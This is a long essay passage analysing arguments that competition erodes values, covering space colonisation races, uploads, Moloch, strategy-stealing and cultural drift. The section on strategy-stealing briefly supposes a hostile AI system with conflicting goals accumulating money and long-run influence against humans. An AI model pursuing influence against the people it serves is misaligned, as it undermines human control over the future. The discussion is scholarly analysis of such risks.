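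In the chapter, regions behind the front need not stay dead. Hanson points out that colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally leave a tiny fraction of their resources with people who give up the race. A few such settlers would be enough to fill a dead region, because they could develop their own oasis and then send seeds to its abandoned neighbours. He assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with fewer resources than an invader would need, so the first settlers could keep what they had.

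Suppose nine in ten lineages at the front leave nobody behind, and the tenth leaves settlers at one oasis in a thousand. The settlers' descendants could eventually occupy the whole region, although their ancestors were a small minority at the front and rarely stopped. The descendants' values might be nothing like those of the typical frontier colonist. Hanson says selection against leaving settlers is weak, so which colonists stay, and what they do, may be somewhat arbitrary.

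This greatly weakens the case for value erosion over most of the settled volume, because the fastest colonists may reach a region first but only those willing to stop will live there afterwards. Hanson notes that selection among the settlers might eventually favour some kinds over others, but leaves that competition for others to analyse. Success in it would presumably depend on local growth or defence, since speed between the stars would no longer matter much.

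Even at the front, selection for speed need not eliminate every value we would recognise. Hanson suggests that very intense competition might favour groups that cooperate along a shared path, so that their seeds don't aim at the same star. This would require colonists to be loyal to their group, though they might also be hostile to everyone outside it.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, Shulman gave the most direct reply to the argument from speed. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or even misery. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since written about "locust-like" values more generally.) Shulman concluded that caring only about expansion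 would gain the Locusts almost nothing beyond an equal share of the universe.

The Eudaimonians can postpone what they care about. They race at close to top speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn resources into welfare. Until then, they look much like Locusts. If the two groups split the resources evenly, the outcome would be half as good as if the Eudaimonians got everything, so it would still contain an enormous number of good lives.

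The Eudaimonians do need to carry their values with them. Shulman expects the fastest colonists to be self-replicating probes, which would already have to store an AI program, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps totaling many exabytes. Instructions to produce welfare later might add one part in a billion to this storage. Since engines, shielding and machinery would weigh far more than the storage, he estimates that the extra instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would then be 0.01 light-years (less than four light-days) behind after the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years. Random differences, such as the spacing of stars and damage from meteorites, would affect the probes' progress far more.

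A reader asked whether welfare can be described compactly enough to fit in a probe. Shulman answered that choosing the instructions is a separate problem from carrying them, and that a civilisation able to build such probes should be able to encode what it has chosen. The probes could also carry a simple instruction to obey later orders sent from behind the front. The designers would then not have to settle every question before launch, but the probes would need a secure way to tell genuine orders from forged ones.

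Shulman concedes that any speed penalty would be too much if the race could go on for ever. We can work out how much territory a slower civilisation keeps in space that doesn't expand. If the two start D light-years apart, and one is slower by a small fraction p, the slower one arrives first everywhere inside a ball with a radius of about D/(2p). The faster one gets everything outside. For a starting distance of 10 light-years:

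| Speed penalty | Radius of the slower civilisation's territory |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 500 light-years |
| One in a million | 5 million light-years |
| One in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years |

The expansion of the universe limits the race, because distant galaxies recede faster than near ones and probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. With Shulman's penalty, the boundary of the slower civilisation's ball would begin to curve noticeably only far beyond that distance, so each side would get about half of what is reachable. With a penalty of 1 per cent, the Eudaimonians would get only a small patch of one galaxy, and the colonists who spent a tenth of their budget on concerts would get slightly less.

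Over such distances, a probe's instructions might also mutate, and a mutant that no longer valued welfare might spread. Shulman replies that computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors. If a probe keeps three copies, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, the chance that two or more are wrong there is about three in a trillion. Error correction protects the Locusts' values as well as the Eudaimonians', but the Eudaimonians need it more because their values do nothing useful until the race is over.

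He also discusses the waste that gave Hanson's paper its title. Colonists might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a tiny chance of reaching the front, or take apart clusters of galaxies to make telescopes that help the leaders go slightly faster. The Eudaimonians would join in at first if this gave them noticeably more territory. As the accessible universe filled up, there would be fewer new colonies to gain, so they could stop, with no reason to use up the last oases.

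Hanson largely agreed with the argument. He accepted that people who controlled much of the initial frontier could control much of whatever remained unburned, if they competed as aggressively as everyone else and used an oasis only once it was too far behind to affect the race. But he said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

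That answer seems right once the probe exists, but someone must first decide to build it. Another commenter doubted that anyone would bother to give probes a permanent goal that didn't benefit the builders. Shulman thought the opposite was more likely, since launching the first seeds would take a huge effort and a plan to make Locusts would inspire few people. Probes that promised defence, scientific information or future happiness would be easier to fund.

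The same commenter argued that if colonists cannot defend an oasis using few resources, they may have to devote everything to weapons even after the race is over. The Eudaimonians would then never reach the stage at which they could safely be different. Shulman replied that the huge distances between stars make attack difficult. He allowed that the need for defence might spoil very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that each unit of energy could support more computation. But the Eudaimonians could still use their resources quickly for something they valued. His reply depends on much the same defensive advantage as Hanson's settlers do, and neither Shulman nor Hanson shows that defenders would keep that advantage against future weapons.

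The probes might also be able to suffer. If a failed probe experiences running out of energy as something like starving, a race in which 63 of every 64 probes fail would cause much misery before it produced any happiness. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, and that the later welfare would outweigh even very unpleasant control programs. The commenter eventually decided he had been somewhat too pessimistic. But Shulman's reply works only for people who think later happiness can make up for earlier suffering. Someone who believes we must never build machines that suffer can't wait until the race is over to act on that value.

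Shulman's argument therefore protects some values much better than others. Colonizers who want to create happy lives can wait billions of years to do so. But those who want to leave nebulae untouched, or to treat every probe decently on the way, have to hold back during the race, which may mean giving up more than one part in a trillion.

### Physics and politics

The speed of light makes this version of the argument clearer than most. Nobody can exceed it, and we can tell who reached a star first without already knowing whose values will prevail. The limit also means that a civilisation left behind can't catch up by working harder, as a firm might. But it reduces what Locusts can gain from their single-mindedness. A probe travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light needs about three and a half times as much kinetic energy as one at 99 per cent, but is only 0.9 per cent faster.

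Hanson assumes that stars go to whoever arrives first, because nobody could enforce property rights against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. That seems right once the seeds have left, but before then governments could agree on how to divide the stars and allow only probes built to respect the division. A colonist would then gain nothing by arriving early at someone else's star. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson accepts that a strong and stable central government could control the pattern of colonisation, and that while the region near Earth was still growing quickly, later and better-equipped expeditions could overrun colonists who broke the rules. The assumption of open access is therefore a prediction about politics near Earth, not a consequence of physics, and Hanson gives a reason to worry that it will hold but doesn't prove it.

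Early diversity of values is a separate assumption. If every probe leaves with the same values and copies them accurately, the race has no differences in values to select among. Hanson's argument can still work from a uniform start if values mutate enough later, but Shulman's error correction would make such mutation much less likely. The mix of values at departure would then matter a great deal. One careless launch could put Locusts on the frontier permanently, while a ban that held for the first few thousand years might keep them off it.

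How long the race must last to eliminate a value depends on how much that value slows the colonists who hold it. At the pace in the example, crossing 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy, would take about 370,000 years and nearly 1,700 generations. Colonists who gave a tenth of their budget to concerts would finish more than 1,000 light-years behind, and would have disappeared from the leading edge long before the crossing ended. Colonists who carried instructions to hold the concerts afterwards would be only about a ten-millionth of a light-year behind, which is less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

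## From winning the competition to losing the values

After identifying a winner, an argument for value erosion still has to show that a value's falling share amounts to a loss, and that competition selects the winner's values as well as its behaviour. Either step can fail even if the argument uses the right measure of success.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Bostrom distinguishes two ways rivals could outcompete his eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and do some things for their own sake. In the first, the rivals gradually take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents die out. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the world's population and wealth keeps shrinking.

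Suppose Nora and Sam start with equal fortunes that earn 5 per cent a year. At the end of each year, Nora spends 3 per cent of her wealth and Sam spends 1 per cent of his. After 100 years Nora holds only about 11.5 per cent of their combined wealth, but she is about six times richer than at the start and would be just as rich if Sam had never existed.

Nora's influence, measured by spending, also shrinks more slowly than her share of wealth. She spends more than Sam in each of the first 54 years, and after a century she still accounts for 28 per cent of their combined spending.

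Bostrom nevertheless thinks a shrinking fraction would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have put to better use. He compares what eudaemonic agents end up with to what they could have had, and by that standard a falling share is sometimes harmless. Later in the essay he accepts that agents without eudaemonic values, such as robots that own property but have no feelings, could be beneficial on balance if they increased total resources.

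Suppose eudaemonic agents own all the wealth that exists, 100 units. Robots then build another 9,800 units, and trade with the robots raises the eudaemonic agents' holdings to 200. Their share has fallen from 100 per cent to 2 per cent, but they have twice as much as before. If the robots had instead claimed 9,800 units of empty land that the eudaemonic agents were about to settle, the same 2 per cent would mean an enormous loss.

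How much people lose by falling behind also depends on what they value. People who want to keep a language alive need enough speakers, but not any particular share of the world's population. People who want as many happy lives as possible lose something whenever resources go to another use. And people who want nobody to be tortured can lose badly even while their own numbers and wealth increase, if the rest of the world grows faster and practises torture.

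### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Suppose Nora and Sam both want forest, and only 1,000 hectares exist. At first each can afford half. Over a century, their combined wealth grows about 27-fold. If the price of forest rises at the same rate, Nora will be able to afford only 115 hectares, even though she is six times richer than she was at the start. But if she bought 500 hectares at the start and never has to sell, Sam can't get them by outbidding her.

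How much a falling share matters therefore depends partly on the currency:

| Currency | When a rival's gain reduces what others have |
|---|---|
| Offspring | Once crowding stops the population from growing |
| Wealth | When total output is fixed, or when people want something nobody can produce more of |
| Copies | Once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware |
| Energy | When the supply is constant, as Van Valen thought it was |
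| Territory | When rivals can take occupied land; otherwise they reduce only what is left to claim |
| Speed | Never directly, though a faster rival may reach a star first |

A falling share is also dangerous if the strong can rob the weak. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep their property forever. Their rivals might seize it in a coup or, more subtly, persuade governments to pass unfair laws. He expects each side to rob the other, but the more productive side to gain overall. If property rights were strictly enforced, the eudaemonic agents might miss out only on resources they never owned.

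Even a general war might not wipe out the eudaemonic agents. Bostrom sees no reason why it should pit all of them against everyone else. If technology let minds bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might strike a good bargain with the coalition that eventually won, and be safe from then on. They would need something the coalition wanted, and many others would presumably pick the losing side.

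### Any purpose can use a winning strategy

Competition acts on what agents do, whatever their reasons. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. A machine that guards better could put the guard out of work without making the parents care any less about their children. Carlsmith thinks that human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI, but that human values could still direct the machines.

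In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) put the general idea in terms of AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence. This influence has to be flexible, meaning that the humans can decide later how to use it. For example, a system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips might start by making money, and people with other goals can make money too.

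If humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources, they could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as a hostile system that controls the remaining 1 per cent. If each group does as well as that system, humans will keep 99 per cent. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. Her *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* gives the mathematics for players who have the same options and compete for shares of a fixed total.

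Taylor found that only a majority coalition can rely on a good general strategy. In one of her games, players do well only if they choose the same action as the majority. A majority coalition can pick an action at random and have all its members take it. If there are ten possible actions, each outsider has only a one-in-ten chance of guessing the right one. Strategy stealing may therefore protect a common value against a rare and ruthless competitor, but it protects a rare value much less when most competitors are ruthless.

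In *Why might the future be good* (2013), Christiano had already rejected the idea that competition tends towards ruthlessness, and said he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. Crawford criticises his argument in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024), and explains that preventing extinction becomes relatively more important if we should expect a good future, while preventing astronomical amounts of suffering does if we shouldn't.

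### Values that get in the way

Christiano treated strategy stealing as a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail. In one of them, agents with 1 per cent of the world's resources threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. Those who hold the other 99 per cent can't copy this strategy if they care about what it would destroy.

Carlsmith thinks failures of this kind are a deeper problem than arms races. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement they could trust would help both. But a Locust civilisation might burn a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. Even a paperclip maximiser would agree to stop such waste, because it wants the matter for paperclips. The Locusts wouldn't, because they want to burn the galaxy. They might still agree to a border if a war would slow them down, but they would burn everything on their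 side of it.

Values can also forbid a winning strategy. Carlsmith's examples are rules against lying, cheating and stealing. Or the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a rival would accept and we wouldn't. People sometimes answer that liberal societies have done well against dictatorships. Carlsmith replies that a century of history covers only a small sample of possible political systems.

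Other values permit the winning strategy but make it use more resources, and it matters a great deal whether this happens once or repeatedly. Suppose two equal groups compete, and a scruple makes one of them lose a tenth of its resources at the start. If they then grow at the same rate, that group's share stays at about 47 per cent. If the scruple instead makes the group grow by 0.1 per cent less in every round, its share falls to 27 per cent after 1,000 rounds and to about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

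Shulman's Eudaimonians give up very little, because they can compete first and create happy lives afterwards. People who insist on protecting fragile human bodies throughout the competition, or who want to help someone now, would have to keep giving something up. If Nora copied Sam and spent 1 per cent a year, she would spend more over the century, about 12.5 times her original fortune instead of 8.9 times. But the people she wants to help in the first year would get only a third as much.

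Carlsmith also suggests that some competitors might gain an advantage by not caring what their successors value, since they wouldn't use resources to prevent change. The resources they save may go to successors who don't share their values, which would be bad for anyone who hoped to preserve the original values. Persuasion can also favour values that are easier to argue for. This would count as transmission in the Price equation.

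A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that many of these disadvantages could affect either side, because bad agents may also have scruples that hold them back. Carlsmith admitted that choosing the rival from all possible value systems was a bit of a cheat. Almost any value has some conceivable rival that would beat it. An argument for value erosion needs a rival that already exists or is likely to arise, and Carlsmith accepts that the process that produces competitors may never produce the dangerous one.

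### Do the winners come to want only power?

If two agents behave identically, selection can't favour the one that wants power for its own sake over the one that wants it in order to build hospitals. But Carlsmith thinks there may be a gradual pressure towards valuing power in itself, because an agent that wants power for a purpose has to stop accumulating it at some point and use it, while one that simply likes power never has to. He expects this pressure to apply even to agents that are only partly like Locusts, and he doesn't claim that pure Locusts will appear suddenly.

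Even if Locusts won, some things we value might survive because they are useful or come with something useful. Carlsmith points out that Locusts would have to build spaceships, and would probably need to be very intelligent if they faced intelligent opponents. If any sufficiently sophisticated mind that models itself is conscious, which he regards as an open question, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. He is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty. Cooperation might survive among the strong, though they would have little reason to be kind to the weak.

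### Changing practices and changing wishes

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. A compromise that satisfies nobody completely doesn't count if the dominant actors could have agreed to it.

Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers had to leave, take up farming or die. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, so Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen this change if they could have decided together.

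He describes two ways competition could permanently shape the future. It could fix a set of practices that everyone has to follow to keep up, or it could change what the competitors want. Practices are more likely to become fixed if technology stops advancing. He thinks technology currently changes too fast for any one set of practices to take over completely.

Changes in what people want are harder to undo than changes in what they do. A woman who takes up farming because her neighbours would otherwise drive her off the land may still wish she could hunt, and she can go back to hunting if the threat disappears. But if competition has left only people who like farming, ending the competition will not bring hunting back, because nobody will want to hunt. Assadi points out that even if people later gain control over the future, they will choose according to values that competition has already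 altered.

The history of farming doesn't clearly show which of these happened. Few people today want to live as hunter-gatherers, but upbringing may explain this better than selection does, since most people today grew up with shops and hospitals. The distinction still matters for any argument that begins with behaviour, because the bakery owner in the earlier example may switch to cheap eggs under pressure and still care about hens as much as ever.

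### Changing what wins

Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents could prevent their rivals from arising. He rejects this as a main strategy because some people alive today would give up leisure to multiply if they could, and because preventing every new variant might require a society that never changed. He proposes altering the fitness function instead, by changing the social conditions that determine who succeeds.

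He prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban. If minds outsource more and more of their abilities, a tax on outsourcing would limit it to the tasks where it is most productive, and the revenue could support eudaemonic minds. These measures change how much wealth a mind gains from being productive.

Suppose a government takes a small percentage of Sam's wealth at the end of each year and gives it to Nora. With a tax of 1 per cent, her share of their combined wealth stays at about half. With a tax of 0.25 per cent, it settles at about 12 per cent, however small it was at the start. Sam still saves more than Nora, but her share no longer falls towards zero.

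Bostrom argues that such subsidies are needed even though people who value eudaemonic lives can pay for them themselves, because the survival of these lives into the distant future is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows their own contribution will make almost no difference, so they spend their money on something else.

A country that taxes its most competitive residents may fall behind other countries. If Nora and Sam's country starts with the same wealth as one populated entirely by people like Sam, its share of the two countries' combined wealth drops from half to about 12 per cent after 200 years. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code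 that people everywhere enforced. It would have no outside rivals, so its policies couldn't put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Assadi identifies three things that might prevent an evolutionary future, not all of which require a singleton. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Independent powers that coordinated strongly could agree to do the same. If defence were much easier than attack, groups could ignore their competitors.

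His example of coordination is a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places, and drew lots for where each would start. They moved one place along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, and a boat no longer gained a better place by getting out earlier than the others.

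States find this harder, partly because they can't always bind themselves to an agreement. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and divide a disputed territory accordingly, the stronger country could use its new land to demand more. Assadi suggests that countries might deposit large sums which they would forfeit if they broke an agreement. That could work between countries that want to keep their money, but no deposit would deter Carlsmith's Locusts from burning resources if that is all they care about.

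When defence is strong, groups competing for territory can no longer use greater wealth or numbers to take each other's land. Assadi cites the Andaman Islands as a possible precedent, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life while the sea protected them from farmers. Defence protects a group well against expropriation but much less against lost opportunity. The islanders kept their islands, but farmers took most of the good land elsewhere.

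A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence had perhaps an 80 per cent chance of having the advantage in space, so that leaving Locusts alone would mean losing only about 20 per cent of the future's value. The 20 per cent estimate seems too low if the Locusts could also claim many of the galaxies nobody had reached yet. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about how wars in space would go.

Assadi uses his three conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that no world government will arise, a 60 per cent chance that strong coordination will then also be absent, and a 50 per cent chance that defence will have no strong advantage if both are missing. The minimum is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. This assumes that humanity survives long enough and that an evolutionary future is certain if all three are missing.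 The second assumption is doubtful, since a value may not disadvantage its holders, or new people may adopt it as fast as competition removes it.

### The cost of control

Each of these escapes could also lead to something worse. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Freedom from competition would let such a state protect music and friendship, but it would also let the state be incompetent or cruel. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least against Locusts, but he finds the necessary control frightening.

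Assadi also doubts that deliberate efforts to stop value erosion would achieve much. If we expect erosion because leaders have little power over history, we should expect them to have little power to stop it. But he notes that people in the Stone Age had no means of deciding together whether to take up farming. Later generations may be able to coordinate across the world, so the failure of earlier people to control history is limited evidence that later generations can't.

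## Arguments that change the measure on the way

Many arguments for value erosion use more than one measure of success. This becomes a problem when the support for a premise uses one measure, the conclusion uses another, and the argument doesn't include an account of how success by one leads to success by the other.

Suppose someone observes that ruthless firms earn more, and concludes that the people of the future will be ruthless. The evidence is about profit and the conclusion is about population. Three questions show what is missing:

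1. Does the argument count the same unit throughout? This one starts with firms and ends with people.
2. Does success in the first currency produce success in the second? Ruthless owners would have to turn their profits into children or converts.
3. Do the two currencies rank the same types in the same order? They don't if ruthless owners have fewer children than other people.

Even if something increases every type's success, the type with the most of it may not be the most successful. Suppose every extra $100,000 leads any family to have 0.1 more children on average, but without any money city families would have one child and farming families would have four. If city families have $500,000 and farming families have $100,000, city families will average 1.5 children and farming families 4.1.

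A writer can legitimately switch measures of fitness by showing how one converts into the other. For example, an investor who pays for copies of uploads turns money into copies at a known price, so the writer can switch between the two as long as they keep track of whose mind the investor is copying.

### Fourteen traps in *Meditations on Moloch*

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, collects fourteen situations in which people's incentives lead to results that hardly any of them want. He names the process after Moloch, the god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In a competition for some X, he says, somebody gets the chance to "throw some other value under the bus for improved X". Those who take the chance prosper, and the others die out. Because X can be anything, this covers a great many cases, but in several of them nobody dies out:

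| Example | What counts as success | Who disappears or loses their place |
|---|---|---|
| Rats on a crowded island | Surviving offspring | Sects of rats that make art |
| Cancer | Copies of a cell | Healthy cells, then the whole body |
| Farming | Land and military strength | Hunter-gatherers who don't take up farming |
| Sweatshops | Profit | Firms that pay more than their rivals |
| Arms races | Military strength | Countries that disarm, if a neighbour invades |
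| Tax competition | Business and revenue | Governments that keep taxes high |
| Corporate welfare, Congress | Donations and votes | Officials who put the country first |
| Fish farms | Monthly profit | Nobody |
| Two-income families | Houses near good schools | Nobody |
| Prisoner's dilemma, dollar auction | A lighter sentence, a dollar | Nobody |
| Education, science | Good jobs, striking results | Nobody |

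Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* summarises all fourteen examples as bad equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. That describes the fish farms well but cancer less well, because cells don't choose how they behave.

A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that stops it costs the owner $300 a month. If every farm uses a filter, each earns $700. One owner then disconnects his and earns $999, while the others earn $699. They copy him until the whole lake is polluted and nobody earns anything.

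No farm closes in this story. If the other 999 owners had kept their filters, Steve would have gone on earning more than they did, and they would have stayed in business on $699 a month. Farms with filters would start to lose money only after more than 700 owners had disconnected theirs. The filters disappear because owners imitate one another, and the owners' values don't change, since Steve ends up begging everyone to sign a pact. An enforceable pact would bring the filters back at once, but a pact among the surviving rats wouldn't bring back art, because none of them would want it.

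Alexander divides the examples by how intense the competition is, which is a separate matter from whether it changes who exists. He says competition in ten of them is intense enough that anyone who keeps their other values dies out, and that competition in education, science, corporate welfare and Congress is too weak for that. But the intense group includes two prisoners who both survive, and the weak group includes officials who can lose their jobs to less scrupulous rivals.

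Farming, which Assadi also uses as an example, is one of Alexander's best cases of selection. Alexander calls it a classic Malthusian trap, but world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, according to ACOUP's history blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). So farmers were displacing hunter-gatherers long before the world was full.

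Cancer is also real selection, but which cells are fitter depends on when we count their copies. Cancerous cells leave more copies than healthy ones for a few years, but they leave none after the body dies.

Alexander concludes from these examples that the process continues until people have given up every value they can trade for an advantage. That would follow if a single competition penalised every value, but his examples involve many different competitions. Parental love may cost a factory owner some profit while helping her children survive, and curiosity may waste a hungry rat's time but be useful to a country in an arms race. If people take part in several of these competitions at once, one may make a value less common while another makes it more common.

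Alexander notices a conflict of this kind in the case of Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. Whether the movement grows depends on whether we count births or adult members. Its supporters calculate that if they start at 2 per cent of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will be half the population within three generations. Alexander replies that, according to one of their own articles, 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull children left at that rate and then had two children per couple, the movement would shrink to under 1 per cent of the population in the same period.

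Alexander also examines in detail how profit could diverge from human welfare. A coffee plantation that cares only about profit still has to please its customers and attract workers, so its profit depends on satisfying human values. This stops being true if the plantation finds a pesticide that secretly makes customers ill, or a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than people do. He doesn't examine how profit, births and military strength could diverge from one another, though his conclusion about all values requires that they don't.

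### Bostrom's wider definition

Bostrom changes the measure of fitness openly. When he proposes altering the conditions for reproductive success, he explains that the term covers "upload duplication and in general the spread of forms of organizations" as well as sexual reproduction.

This prevents a misunderstanding but provides no way to add the three together. Suppose one kind of partnership spreads to a thousand firms with ten workers each, while a single corporation runs a million copies of one upload. The partnership is ahead in forms of organisation and the upload in copies, but we can't determine from Bostrom's definition which has had more reproductive success.

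This change of measure hardly matters for his policy proposal, because a government can tax copying, subsidise children and regulate firms without deciding how many firms equal one child. It matters more in his argument for a singleton, where he says that powers which support eudaemonic lives at the expense of productivity will become marginal, die out or give up their policies. A more productive power can make a rival marginal in the world economy without attacking it. For the rival to die out, the more productive power must also be willing and able to destroy it, which is a separate claim about war.

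In another part of the essay, Bostrom does make the change from offspring to copies part of his argument, and he gives reasons to think it would change which types win. Jokes, dancing and poetry may have evolved because they are hard-to-fake signs of a good mate, as a peacock's tail is. Bostrom doubts that such displays would stay useful among uploads, which reproduce by copying and have no need to attract mates. Uploads could also prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect their minds, much as lenders now rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. And some displays that did survive might be worthless, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

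His main conclusion is also modest enough that some shifting between measures of fitness doesn't defeat it. He wants only to undermine confidence that evolution will go well, so he needs just a few measures under which it plausibly might not.

### Hanson's changing measures

Hanson measured fitness by copies of uploads in 1994, descendants in 1997, speed at the frontier in 1998 and descendants again in his 2009 dream-time essay. In his recent posts, the unit is often a whole culture.

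By "culture" Hanson means norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as how many children a respectable couple has. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces his interest in whole cultures to an analogy with biology, where he thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and that war, famine and disease quickly eliminated those that went wrong. Now, he argues, a single elite culture dominates, its norms change fast, and cultures hardly ever die. He concludes that norms are drifting in harmful directions because too little selection corrects them.

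Unlike most writers on value erosion, Hanson worries in these posts about too little competition rather than too much. He still expects a loss of values, but a different one, in which fertile and insular groups such as the Amish and the Haredim could replace the present civilisation within a few centuries. He says these groups double every twenty years, a rate at which two million people would become eight billion in 240 years.

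Whether the elite culture is maladaptive depends on what we count. By Hanson's own account, it has displaced hundreds of thousands of other cultures, so it is perhaps the most successful in history by number of followers, and does badly only by number of descendants. One reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that ideas and genes compete for some of the same resources, and gave the effect of education on fertility as an example. Another recalled that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, compare falling fertility to a peacock's tail and explain it by what people treat as high status. If they're right, low fertility may be spreading because selection on imitation is strong, not because selection is absent.

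Hanson added another measure in a May 2026 post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that the strongest source of selection was covert politics among foragers, war among farmers, and capitalism in the industrial era. Nations and activist movements have since restrained capitalism, but he calls it "our most powerful adaptive engine" and expects it eventually to bring other norms into line, though he thinks the Amish or similar groups might take over first.

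So the same post describes one future for people who are good at making money and another for people who are good at having children. Hanson suggests connecting them by letting capitalists pay parents to raise profitable children. Wealth would then convert into descendants, as it does when an investor buys copies of an upload. But he acknowledges in *The End of Culture*, also on Overcoming Bias, that most people hate the idea of letting capitalism run their fertility and government.

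*The End of Culture* also proposes markets that estimate the "future adaptive success" of small groups, with rewards for leaders whose groups' estimates rise. Somebody would have to define adaptive success before the bets could be paid out. A leader would encourage early marriage if the market paid for descendants, but might discourage it if the market paid for wealth. A reader of Overcoming Bias raised the same problem when he asked whether it matters in what sense we are "adaptive". For large groups, Hanson suggests proxies such as the date when a million people live in space, because a collapse of civilisation would delay it. That date might be a good measure of avoiding collapse, but the Amish could become most of the world's population without sending anyone into space.

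These works share the general theory that selection eventually shapes whatever varies and is inherited, and that the strongest selection process shapes the most, but they predict different winners. Uploads who accept low wages, the fastest colonists and the Amish would win different competitions under different conditions. Hanson sometimes distinguishes these competitions himself. *Our Big Oops* says that uploads would naturally have wages near subsistence, but would add to selection between cultures only if they were free to develop their own.

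To compare the strength of these processes, he would need a common scale, such as how much each one changes the share of people who hold a given value. If differences in births lower that share by 0.1 percentage points a year and imitation raises it by 0.5, imitation is the stronger process and the value is spreading. This would make the general theory testable one value at a time, but someone would have to measure these changes.

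### Four winners

Consider four competitors that each succeed by one measure, 500 years from now:

- A childless endowment started with $1 billion, earned 2 per cent a year above inflation and reinvested all of it.
- A poor religious community started with a million members, doubled every 50 years and owns $1,000 per member.
- A clan of 10 billion uploads spends everything it earns on rented hardware.
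- A slow civilisation of 100 million people has $10 trillion and one distant star system, which nobody can take from it. It keeps its population constant and hardly expands.

| Measure | Endowment | Religious community | Upload clan | Slow civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living human descendants | 0 | 1 billion | 0 | 100 million |
| Wealth | $20 trillion | $1 trillion | 0 | $10 trillion |
| Copies of one mind | 0 | 0 | 10 billion | 0 |
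| Minds that may carry its values | A dozen trustees | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Energy under its control | Whatever its assets produce | Food and fuel for a billion people | Only what it rents | The light of a star |
| Territory | Land it has bought | Farmland | None | A star system |
| Speed through space | 0 | 0 | 0 | Barely above 0 |

The endowment is first in wealth and last in minds that may carry its values, and the clan is the reverse. The religious community has ten times as many people as the slow civilisation and a tenth of its wealth. If we follow Bostrom and count copies as reproduction, the clan moves from joint last to first in offspring. The slow civilisation comes first in speed because it is the only one of the four in space, though any serious colonist would be much faster.

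Some of these competitors could convert one kind of success into another. The endowment earns $400 billion a year. At $10 a year per em, the figure in Hanson's example of hidden copies, it could run 40 billion copies of somebody and overtake the clan. But it would then have to stop reinvesting its earnings, and reinvestment is how it got rich. The clan has no surplus to convert. The endowment couldn't buy the star system at any price if the system's owners refused to sell.

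The endowment's lead in wealth may also have a limit. In his May 2026 post, Hanson imagines foundations that reinvest all their returns until interest rates fall to the economy's growth rate. An endowment earning that rate would keep its share of the world's wealth but could no longer increase it.

Civilisations also rank differently depending on whether fitness means how much they have or how fast they grow. The slow civilisation keeps everything it has, but its share of the total falls whenever others grow.

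### Several routes to one conclusion

The best defence of an argument that changes its measure is that it may be several arguments. We don't know whether births, capital, copying or space travel will matter most in the distant future. But if each separately threatens the values we care about, we don't need to know, and we don't need to convert one measure into another.

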